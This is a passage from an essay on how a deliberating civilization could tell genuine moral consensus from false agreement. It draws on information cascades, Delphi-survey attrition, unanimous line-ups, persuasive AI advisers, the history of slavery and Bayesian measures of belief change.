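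The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next two people. A fifth of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer. (In the original model, undecided people toss a coin, and the share of wrong cascades rises to 2/7.) By the time ten people have chosen, there is a 98 per cent chance that a cascade has begun. If 101 people pooled their evidence instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

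A million people in a cascade provide only as much evidence as the two who started it. This makes cascades fragile. If someone publishes one new piece of evidence against the plan, no stronger than what each person already has, people start using their own evidence again.

Bikhchandani and colleagues chose to model the case in which people learn least from one another, where they see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If people could see the evidence too, enough contrary evidence would eventually correct an early mistake. People who deliberate about morality normally give reasons, so cascades should be less of a danger among those who follow the arguments closely than among those who rely on polls or on an earlier generation's view that the question was settled.

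### Hiding one's opinion

People in a cascade sincerely accept the majority's conclusion. Others may only pretend to accept it, because they would lose friends or a job if they dissented openly. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification.

For example, ten people might all publicly support a plan that they privately oppose. Two of them would speak out if at least one other person already had, a third would if two had, a fourth if three had, and so on. Nobody is willing to go first, so public support is unanimous, and this false consensus could last indefinitely. But if one of the first two becomes slightly braver and speaks first, the others follow until all ten openly oppose the plan. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that Kuran's 1989 work allows for sudden shifts like this, but only under particular conditions.

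Milder pressures can also lead people to agree for the wrong reasons. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an article on surveys and expert panels, warns that junior panellists may defer to senior ones, and that people may endorse statements that seem professionally or ethically proper even when they privately disagree. The second problem is probably worse for moral questions, because people may worry that an unpopular answer will make them look immoral.

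### Seeing other people's answers

People can also influence one another when they have no reason to conform. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, divided into twelve groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Students earned money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates on another two, and nothing about the others' estimates on the remaining two.

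When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer working outward from the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side to capture it.

This experiment used factual questions of moderate difficulty, and the harmful effects were weaker on easier ones. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that people follow one another even more on questions without definite answers, but they did not test this. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) questions their result and cites earlier research in which people made better estimates after seeing statistics or arguments from others. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022),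 Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on how centralized the network is and how people's initial estimates are distributed.

Social influence is most harmful when people start with a shared bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that they then move towards the most common answers and cluster more tightly around the wrong value. Nobody can check whether people's initial moral opinions are biased, so growing agreement alone does not justify more confidence.

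### When dissenters leave

Agreement can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 members of a group favor settling the galaxy and 40 oppose it. In each round of discussion, 2 per cent of the remaining supporters leave, and so do 15 per cent of the remaining opponents, who are tired of being outnumbered.

| Rounds completed | Supporters left | Opponents left | Support among those left |
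|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 3 | 56 | 25 | 70% |
| 5 | 54 | 18 | 75% |
| 10 | 49 | 8 | 86% |

The table rounds the expected numbers to whole people. The group passes a two-thirds threshold after three rounds. After ten, support has reached 86 per cent, although the remaining supporters make up less than half of the original group.

Researchers have studied this problem in Delphi surveys, in which panellists answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. *Core outcomes in neonatology* (Webbe, Duffy and colleagues, 2019) used one to decide which outcomes trials of newborn care should measure. Of the 414 people who started, 173 completed all three rounds.

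| Group | Started | Finished | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 244 | 53 | 22% |
| Nurses and allied professionals | 53 | 33 | 62% |
| Doctors | 83 | 59 | 71% |
| Researchers | 34 | 28 | 82% |

Parents and former patients made up 59 per cent of those who started but only 31 per cent of those who finished. Their priorities also differed from the professionals'. In the first round, their average scores correlated at 0.51 with the doctors' scores, while the doctors' and researchers' scores correlated at 0.96. If Webbe and colleagues had counted all participants together, the professionals would have gained influence by staying longer. They avoided this by accepting an outcome only if more than 70 per cent of each group considered it critical.

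This rule does not help if the parents who left disagreed with the parents who stayed. Webbe and colleagues therefore compared the first-round scores of people who left early with those of people who took part in every round. The two groups scored 19 outcomes differently, and two of these differences could have changed the result.

Other panels provide less evidence of a problem. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, 74 people completed the first-round survey of practice standards and 38 completed the second. The first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed did not differ significantly, but the sample was small and the significance test was strict, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more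 likely to leave. The review *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* finds that most studies say little about why people left, so nobody knows how common this is. A long reflection would have far more than three rounds, which would give participants more chances to leave.

### When dissenters get tired

Dissenters may also stay but stop objecting. A group of twelve might need a unanimous decision and have two dissenters, each with a 10 per cent chance per day of giving in from exhaustion, independently of the other and of who is right. After 30 days, the chance that the group is unanimous is about 92 per cent. That chance is the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so the dissenters' change of position adds no evidence that the majority is right.

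Courts face a version of this problem when a jury can't agree. In *Allen v. United States* (1896), the US Supreme Court approved an instruction that asked jurors in the minority to consider whether their doubts were reasonable when so many equally honest and intelligent jurors did not share them. This is good advice if the majority reached their opinions independently. But a juror who has argued for days may hear it as a request to give in, and no one can tell from the verdict whether she was persuaded or worn down.

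A group could instead lower its threshold after a long deadlock. In 1996, Pope John Paul II let the cardinals replace the two-thirds requirement for electing a pope with an absolute majority after some thirty failed ballots. A bare majority could then win by waiting, without persuading anyone else. In 2007, Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds requirement, even for the runoff between the two leading candidates after a long deadlock.

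Neither kind of rule removes the problem. A threshold that falls over time gives the majority a reason to wait, while a fixed one favors whichever side can hold out longer. How long people can hold out depends partly on how much of a burden deliberation is for them. Webbe and colleagues suggest that parents may have left their panel because they had children to care for. A civilization could reduce the advantage of holding out longer by paying participants, giving them breaks, and letting tired members pass their arguments on to new ones.

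### Why unanimity can lower confidence

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one if a shared influence sometimes makes everyone agree, as the example of the twenty voters showed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can be true even when such influences are rare.

They consider witnesses who try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. But there is a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks different from everyone else in it. In that case each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone sees the line-up, these figures give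 the following probabilities of guilt when every witness picks him:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | If line-ups are never biased | If 1 per cent are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 13 | Over 99.9% | 52% |

When witnesses identify a suspect in a line-up, the first few identifications make his guilt more likely. But thirteen witnesses who each have only a 52 per cent chance of recognizing a guilty man would almost never all pick him in a fair line-up. If all thirteen do, the line-up was probably biased, and their agreement is almost no evidence of his guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

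Gunn and colleagues connect this result to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud's explanation is that the court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points in his favor. If nobody had found anything to say in his defense, the judges might have overlooked something.

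Unanimity is suspicious only if a fair process would probably have left some people unconvinced. If each witness had a 99 per cent chance of recognizing a guilty suspect, thirteen unanimous witnesses would make guilt about 99.7 per cent likely, even with the same risk of a biased line-up. So we need not worry that nearly everyone thinks torturing someone for fun is wrong, but it would be stranger if everyone agreed about which minds should fill the galaxy. A civilization could estimate in advance how much disagreement an honest debate would leave on each question, then investigate if it found much less.

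### Persuasive advisers

Future deliberators may rely on AI advisers, which could influence far more people than any human speaker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political opinions, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again.

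Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

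The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they could provide. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier research in which factual detail also mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, although another study found a substantial benefit from tailoring.

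Suppose 60 per cent of people favor a plan and 40 per cent oppose it. If everyone talks to an adviser that argues for the plan, and it converts 48 per cent of opponents without changing anyone else's mind, support rises to 79 per cent. If the adviser instead argues against the plan and converts 48 per cent of supporters, opposition rises to 69 per cent. Either result would satisfy a stopping rule that requires two-thirds agreement, so whoever instructed the adviser would have chosen the outcome.

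The experiments are only an illustration, because they measured opinions about British policies just after one conversation. Views about the long-term future might be harder to change, and people might reconsider when they hear the other side. Persuasion can also be legitimate, since people who change their minds because they learned relevant facts may reach an agreement that is better founded than before. But an adviser can mislead people with accurate facts by leaving out those that favor the other side.

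Even if nobody tries to manipulate anyone, a billion people who consult the same system will tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes will be far from independent.

### Testing for false agreement

Secret ballots are the obvious test for preference falsification. They don't detect cascades, because people in a cascade actually believe the majority's conclusion. Finding a cascade would also require asking people what they would think if they didn't know anyone else's opinion, a question they may find hard to answer.

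People who fear exposure may not trust even a secret ballot. Each person can instead toss a coin in private, answer "I oppose the plan" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then identify a dissenter from her answer. If 65 per cent say they oppose the plan, about 50 of those points come from people who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 per cent of people actually oppose it.

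Comparing isolated groups is a better test for cascades. If each person's evidence is right two times in three, a cascade in one group gives odds of 4 to 1 that its conclusion is right, however large the group is. If five groups with no contact all end up in cascades for the same answer, the odds that it is right are 1,024 to 1. The groups would still share a history, but a civilization could give them different AI advisers, randomly assigning some groups one that argues for the plan and others one that argues against it. If all the groups still reach the same conclusion, the advisers' skill at persuasion probably doesn't explain the agreement.

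Some groups should also reconsider the question without discussion. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of AI judges agreed unanimously on 43 per cent of 280 candidate answers at first, and on 94 per cent after a round of debate. But when the judges reconsidered without seeing one another's verdicts or reasons, they agreed unanimously on 84 per cent, so most of the increase did not require debate.

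People may differ from AI judges, but they also change their minds for several reasons at once. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* analyzed 2,298 reasons that people in three Delphi surveys gave for changing their scores. The most common, with 482 responses, was having time to reflect. Another 424 responses involved considering other people's perspectives, including 291 that came from seeing other participants' scores. Without a comparison group, it would be hard to tell how much of the agreement came from reflection and how much from imitation.

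**Following up with people who left** is the most direct test for attrition. Organizers should keep reporting support as a share of the original group and ask former members what they now think. If they can't reach someone, they can count her as opposed and check whether the result still holds. In the example with 60 supporters and 40 opponents, counting everyone who left as opposed would reduce support after ten rounds from 86 per cent to 49 per cent. Organizers can also keep inviting people who have missed a round, as planned in *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* to reduce the risk of false consensus. This may not always matter, since Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues (2021), in *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey*, found that two ways of inviting people to later rounds produced similar results.

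**Protecting dissent** makes people less likely to hide their opinions or give up. A civilization could guarantee that critics keep their jobs, have access to the same information as everyone else, and receive a public answer to their objections. If opposition disappears under these conditions, that is better evidence of real agreement than if it disappears when critics have something to lose. But a society that pays people to disagree will always have dissenters, so their presence would be weak evidence that serious objections remain. Critics should have a right to be heard but not a veto, which some might use to get a better deal.

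Even protected dissenters can give in from exhaustion, but newcomers to the debate can help detect this. Organizers could give them a full record of the arguments, including the dissenters' best case, without telling them how anyone voted. If the original group went from a 60-40 split to unanimity, but the newcomers split about 60-40 after studying the same arguments, the arguments alone probably don't explain why the dissenters gave in.

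## Does agreement that lasts count for more?

If a civilization waits, new people will join its debates anyway, because people die and others are born. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, co-host Arden Koehler asked whether the long reflection might turn out to be ordinary politics. Ord answered that it would have to meet a much higher standard. People would need to try to track the truth, and to reach the kind of consensus "you expect people in a thousand years to agree with". He contrasted this with a truce, whose terms reflect how much power each group has today.

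Ord's standard involves a prediction, so people could meet it without waiting a thousand years. But the government that redesigned its schools could make the same prediction, as long as it expected to keep control of them. Expected agreement is a sign of truth only if people expect it because the case for the view is strong.

### What time can add

Passions fade with time, so people who vote against settling space in the year after a frightening accident may think differently ten years later. Their interests may change too. Someone who owns a fleet of starships has a reason to favor early settlement, but her grandchildren may have sold the ships. New arguments also appear, and people with no earlier position to defend join the debate.

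An agreement that formed while little was at stake can also break up when people's interests change. Ord observed that people who discuss the ideal future are not yet fighting fiercely over it, but might start once they realize they could bring one about. Even a century of agreement may therefore end once people are able to reach other galaxies.

Time makes these changes possible but does not guarantee them. Suppose parents and schools pass on the prevailing view, and each generation has a 2 per cent chance of abandoning it if it is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. Over a thousand years, or about 50 generations, a right view has a 36 per cent chance of surviving and a wrong one has an 8 per cent chance. Survival therefore multiplies the odds that the view is right by less than five. If the teaching is so effective that each generation has a 2 per cent chance of abandoning the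 view whether it is right or wrong, surviving a thousand years is no evidence that it is right.

Suppose a group of newcomers studies the best case on each side, and would accept a right view 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent of the time. If two such groups independently accept the view, the odds that it is right rise by a factor of nine, a larger increase than the 50 generations provided.

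### The long acceptance of slavery

Mesopotamian laws from about four thousand years ago contain rules about slaves, and Brazil abolished slavery only in 1888. For most of the time in between, powerful people in most large societies accepted slavery. Anyone who judged moral views by their age would have concluded, even in 1888, that slavery had far better support than abolition.

Time did little to test this agreement about slavery. New generations joined the debate, but enslaved people had no say in it. Each generation of owners benefited from slavery as the last had, so the interests of those who decided stayed the same. Even careful thinkers such as Aristotle defended slavery, so support for it was not a passing passion that would have faded with a delay. New arguments did appear. Aristotle's *Politics* mentions people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, but owners could ignore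 them without losing anything.

An Athenian could have noticed this flaw in the test without hindsight, and without taking any view on whether slavery was wrong, by asking who had agreed to slavery. If enslaved people had counted, there might never have been an agreement.

Moral views can also change quickly after long stability. Ord pointed out that animal welfare and environmentalism were not part of common-sense morality for most of history, then became central to it within a generation. Koehler replied that factory farming and climate change had kept getting worse anyway. Ord also described a civilization that stays on a bad path for millions of years although it could turn back at any time. Its views would have lasted far longer than a thousand years.

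### Counting tests instead of years

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, gives a simple way to reason about survival. Suppose a view has a fixed but unknown chance q of passing each independent test, and every value of q between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start. The chance of passing n tests in a row is qⁿ, which averages 1/(n+1) over all the values of q. For n+1 tests the average is 1/(n+2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that a view passes the next test after passing n, which is (n+1)/(n+2). The chance that it fails is therefore

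1/(n+2).

Under the rule, the chance that a view fails its next test is one half if it is untested, 10 per cent after it has passed eight tests, and 1 per cent after 98. The answer depends on what counts as a test. Suppose someone in 1800 applied the rule to the view that slavery was acceptable, which had by then lasted at least 3,000 years.

| What counts as a test | Number passed | Chance of failing the next |
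|---|---|---|
| A year | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| A generation | 150 | 0.7% |
| A free debate that included enslaved people | 0 | 50% |

The first figure is a reasonable forecast of whether most slaveholders would still accept slavery in 1801, but it isn't evidence of how that view would fare in a fair debate.

To meet Ord's standard, a view would have to pass every test of the next thousand years. Under the same assumptions, a view that has passed n tests has a chance of (n+1)/(n+m+1) of passing m more. If the thousand years include ten real tests, a view that has already passed ten has a 52 per cent chance of passing them all. It would need to have passed 89 to have a 90 per cent chance.

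This may be too pessimistic, because the rule gives no weight to the possibility that a view is certain to pass every test. Someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance of this, and otherwise applies the rule, should be 90 per cent confident after eight passes that the view will never fail. But the rule also assumes that future tests will be as hard as past ones, and they may be harder, especially if later generations reason better.

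### How scientists' agreement compares

Some scientific claims seem certain to last. In *What is future-proof science?*, the first chapter of his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) proposes a way to recognize them. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He argues that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met these conditions.

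Vickers doesn't require a waiting period to establish that agreement will last. Branch (2024) notes in the review *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science* that Vickers's book discusses how quickly scientists came to agree that the virus SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19. If Vickers is right, people can sometimes identify lasting agreement by looking at who agrees now and how firmly.

Part of Vickers's evidence in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* comes from cases in which scientists first agreed on something and later observed it directly. His examples include the double-helix structure of DNA and continental drift, which satellites can now measure.

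In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai points out that Vickers ultimately relies on this good record, and that it would count for less if scientists could reach 95 per cent agreement by following the crowd. Alai suggests that successful predictions can give scientists a better reason to agree. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's theory to predict the position of Neptune to within about one degree. By Alai's estimate, a false theory had about one chance in 180 of doing so well by luck. Such a success may still show only that part of a theory is true, and physicists later replaced Newton's.

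Nineteenth-century physics looks like a counterexample to the 95 per cent criterion, since physicists were confident of claims that turned out to be false. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, replies that these physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, so their community was not diverse enough. He adds that he can make the criterion as strict as he likes, because he offers it as a sufficient condition for a claim to last, not a necessary one. Branch objects that Vickers never defines diversity of perspectives, and that the criterion becomes less interesting the stricter it gets.

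The demand for diversity is easier to defend in the case of slavery than in the case of physics. Enslaved people knew what slavery was like and had no stake in defending it, so leaving them out of the debate removed the most relevant perspective. We can't easily tell whether a more varied group of physicists would have doubted classical physics sooner.

The 95 per cent threshold is harder to apply to ethics. According to Branch, Vickers himself calls strong consensus on positive claims in philosophy "vanishingly rare". Even on early abortion, fewer than 82 per cent of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey gave the same answer. Easy moral questions may meet the threshold, but settling them doesn't require a long reflection.

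Ethics also lacks the track record that makes the criterion credible in science, because people can check past moral agreements only against their own moral views. A civilization that adopted the criterion would therefore have good reason to prefer broad agreement to narrow, but no comparable reason to think broad agreement had never been wrong.

### Do people keep the opinions they form by deliberating?

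Deliberative polls give some evidence of how long people keep the opinions they form in discussion. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed 523 American voters who did this over a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 and compared them with a control group of 844.

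Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the 47 proposals. By the end of the weekend, their average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. But ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back, and the remaining effects seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group.

Deliberation did seem to affect how participants meant to vote. A year after the weekend, they favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement.

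Opinions lasted better in a later online poll on voting and elections, with more than 500 participants. The follow-up report, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives results from about three months later. The table shows the percentage of participants who took each position.

| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For restoring felons' voting rights on release | 50 | 65 | 58 |
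| Against letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls and the count | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| For ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| For auditing a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 |

About half of the change lasted on the first three proposals, and all of it lasted on the fourth. These figures probably overstate how well opinions last, because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported only policy changes that were still significant after three months. The two polls also differed in their topics and in how long the organizers waited, so it is hard to say why one poll's effects lasted more than the other's.

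A return to old opinions does not show that the new ones were mistaken. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the judgments of participants in a deliberation are most useful soon after they have considered the competing arguments. Later, people go back to their usual friends and news sources and forget the arguments, which is different from finding flaws in them. Nor does keeping an opinion show that it is correct, since people may keep it only because everyone around them shares it.

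A better test would be to recruit a new random sample every few decades and give it briefing materials that include any new evidence. If the samples started with different opinions but reached the same conclusion, that conclusion would have passed several tests, even if public opinion had drifted back each time.

### What a fair test over time would require

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He thought people may presume an opinion is true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but may not assume its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. His example was Newton's physics, which he said people could not trust so fully if they were not free to question it. Physicists remained free to do so, and early in the twentieth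 century they found better theories.

Inviting people to challenge the prevailing view does little if nobody tries, because the view might then last only for lack of challengers. Mill expected people to dispute fewer and fewer doctrines as knowledge improved, and he wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents. A civilization could pay a new group in each generation to try seriously to overturn the prevailing view.

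Some constitutions already require agreement to last. Sweden's parliament must normally pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and Denmark also requires a referendum. The delay lets passions cool and gives voters a chance to replace their representatives. If a bad proposal has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one vote, it has a 4 per cent chance of passing two independent votes. But if the same parties and newspapers still support it, so that passing the first vote gives it an 80 per cent chance of passing the second, the overall chance is 16 per cent. Finland's parliament can skip the wait if five sixths of those voting declare an amendment urgent, which is most likely when passions are high.

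An election or two would be too short a test for a decision about the galaxies. A fair test would also have to meet several conditions:

1. Most people in the second vote did not take part in the first, and they learned about the question from critics of the plan as well as supporters.
2. Critics had the time and money to look for new evidence, and voters heard what they found.
3. Everyone who would bear the costs could vote, or had a representative if they could not speak for themselves.
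4. Nobody took an irreversible step between the votes.
5. People decided in advance what result would count as failure.

Even then, supporters of a rejected plan could keep proposing it. If each attempt independently has a 4 per cent chance of passing both votes, a bad plan has about a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in 17 attempts. People should therefore count the plan's earlier failures when they judge how much its eventual success proves.

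## How could a civilization tell that it has little left to learn?

A civilization that keeps testing its conclusions must eventually decide that further tests would teach it little. Under the July 2023 proposal, the reflection would continue as long as people were still changing their minds.

Changes in belief can keep shrinking and still add up to a large change, which makes it hard to tell how much is left to learn. Suppose support for a plan rises by 10 percentage points in the first century of debate and by five in the second. If the increase keeps halving every century, support never rises by more than 20 points in total. But if the increase is a third of its original size in the third century, a quarter in the fourth, and so on, support rises by 29 points over ten centuries and 52 over a hundred. The increases in the two patterns differ by less than a point in the third century. In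 the tenth century of the second pattern, support rises by only one point, which a poll could easily miss, yet it rises another 23 over the next ninety centuries.

People therefore need to know why their beliefs are changing more slowly. They may have heard nearly all the relevant arguments, or they may have stopped looking for new ones.

### How expert panels decide when to stop

Researchers who run Delphi surveys face a small version of this problem, because they must decide how many times to ask the same experts the same questions. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* notes that there is no generally accepted criterion for stopping. Of the 287 health studies covered by *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, 30 per cent ended after a preset number of rounds, 23 per cent when the panel reached consensus, and only 9 per cent when its answers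 became stable. Nearly half did not make their criterion clear. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* advises researchers to choose their stopping conditions before collecting data, to avoid arbitrary decisions along the way.

If researchers stop as soon as a panel agrees, the agreement may be temporary, and panellists who know the rule may side with the majority just to finish the survey. In 1979, Dajani, Sincoff and Talley proposed testing for stability before agreement. Researchers keep running rounds until the distribution of answers stops changing from one round to the next, however many panellists agree. They then check whether the panel has reached a consensus, has a majority view, or remains divided, and they can stop in any of these cases.

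Suppose 100 panellists answer two questions in two rounds.

| Question | Round one | Round two | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people settle the galaxy this century? | 45 yes, 45 no, 10 unsure | 47 yes, 44 no, 9 unsure | 0.1 |
| Should very simple minds have legal rights? | 55 yes, 35 no, 10 unsure | 75 yes, 20 no, 5 unsure | 8.8 |

The last column gives a common measure of change. On the second question, if opinion had not changed, the best estimate of the number of yes answers in each round would be the average, 65. The actual numbers differ from this by 10, so each contributes 10²/65, or about 1.5. The other answers contribute in the same way. With three possible answers, a total above 5.99 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if opinion had not changed. (The calculation treats the two rounds as separate samples, which is only approximately right when the same people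 answer twice.)

The researchers therefore keep asking about legal rights, even though three quarters of the panel now agree, and stop asking about the galaxy, where the panel is still split almost evenly. This protects them from acting on a sudden shift in opinion. But the split over the galaxy may be stable only because nobody offered a new argument between the rounds.

Panellists can also remain unsure after their answers stop changing. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked privacy experts how to measure whether artificial records reveal anything about the people whose data was used to create them. The researchers stopped after three rounds, when the answers no longer changed significantly, and only then measured agreement. The experts endorsed ten of the eleven statements. On the other, which suggested a numerical threshold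 for one kind of risk, they agreed only that they were uncertain. A rule to continue only while people are changing their answers would end the inquiry at that point, even though the question is unresolved.

### When a test fails to find a change

A statistical test can fail to find a change in opinion because none occurred or because the panel is too small to reveal it. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, describe seven statistical methods for deciding when to stop surveying a panel. They illustrate one with eleven imaginary experts who rate a statement from 1 to 5 in two rounds. Ten of the eleven change their rating in the second round, three of them by three points. Because some move up and others down, the average rises only from 2.73 to 3.55, which is not a statistically significant change, and Kalaian and Kasim conclude that the researchers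 should drop the statement from the next round. But the number of experts giving an extreme rating rises from two to six, so the panel could well be splitting into opposed camps.

Even the average may have changed a good deal. With only eleven experts, the same figures are compatible with a true rise of about two points on the five-point scale.

Kalaian and Kasim also describe a test that requires positive evidence of stability. In their example, six experts' ratings in two rounds have a correlation of 0.77, which is fairly high but not statistically significant for such a small group, so the researchers must ask again. A small panel therefore tends to continue under this test, whereas it would tend to stop under a test that looks for evidence of change. A civilization about to do something irreversible should require evidence of stability. It could state in advance the largest change it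 would ignore, and stop only when the data rule out anything larger.

The more often a group tests whether its opinions have settled, the more likely it is to stop by chance while they are still changing. *Consensus on the definition, components, timeframe and grading of composite outcome*, the protocol for a study of lung complications after surgery, has researchers repeat a statement in the next round if the answers to it changed significantly. Suppose opinion on a statement is shifting, and each comparison between rounds has an even chance of detecting the shift. Researchers stop repeating the statement the first time they miss the shift, so there is a 94 per cent chance that they will have called opinion stable by the fourth comparison. Requiring several comparisons in a row to show no significant change would reduce this risk.

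### How much should a rational person expect to change her mind?

Delphi tests use people's answers. If people also report how confident they are, we can work out how much we should still expect their views to change.

Suppose Maya is 80 per cent confident that very simple minds have moral status. She is waiting for a study that has a two-thirds chance of supporting this view. If it does, her confidence will rise to 90 per cent, and otherwise it will fall to 60 per cent. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 80 per cent, which is her confidence now. If she is rational, her current confidence will always equal this average, because if she expected the study to raise her confidence on average, she would already have reason to be more confident. She may think a rise is more likely than a fall, as she does here, but then the fall must be larger.

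Maya can expect her credence to move, though not in any particular direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is her credence. Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when she is certain either way. They show that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty.

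The proof takes two lines. Let p′ be her credence after the next piece of evidence, and let E stand for the average over everything she might learn. Since E[p′] = p,

E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p²

In Maya's study, the expected movement is 2/3 × 0.1² + 1/3 × 0.2² = 0.02. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and will be either 0.09 or 0.24 after the study. Its expected value is 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.24 = 0.14, so the expected fall is also 0.02.

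If Maya eventually learns the answer for certain, her total expected movement is 0.16. If she learns it all at once, there is an 80 per cent chance that her credence rises by 0.2 and a 20 per cent chance that it falls by 0.8, so the expected squared change is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The expected total is the same if she learns gradually, through a thousand small discoveries. It would not be the same if she added up the changes without squaring them, because many tiny rises and falls can add up to any total.

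### Settled or stalled?

A measure of recent belief change can't show whether people have found the answer or only stopped making progress. Their remaining uncertainty helps distinguish the two. Each row of the table shows a group's reported credence in a moral claim over a century.

| Credence | Recent movement | Uncertainty left | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.99 | None | 0.01 | The group considers the question settled. |
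| Stays at 0.6 | None | 0.24 | Inquiry has stalled. |
| Swings between 0.4 and 0.8 | Large | 0.16 to 0.24 | People overreact to each new argument or forget the old ones. |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.01 | No objection has turned up, or people have ignored the objections. |

Suppose a group keeps assigning a probability of 0.6 to a moral claim. If it ever learned whether the claim is true, the average squared change in that probability would be 0.24. If the probability hasn't moved for a century, either no further evidence is available or nobody is finding it, and someone should find out which before the deliberation ends. The proposal's measure of updating would treat this group the same as one that stays at 0.99, because neither is updating.

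The opposite problem arises in the third row, where people keep updating but learn little. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20 per cent more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. If people reflecting on morality do the same, a rule that they must deliberate until they stop updating could keep them deliberating over passing changes of mood.

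Repeated large swings in credence are easy to recognize as excessive. One of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds implies that a rational person who starts at 0.8 has less than a 5 per cent chance of ever accumulating more than about 2.2 in movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in credence. Nine moves between 0.8 and 0.3, in either direction, add up to 2.25.

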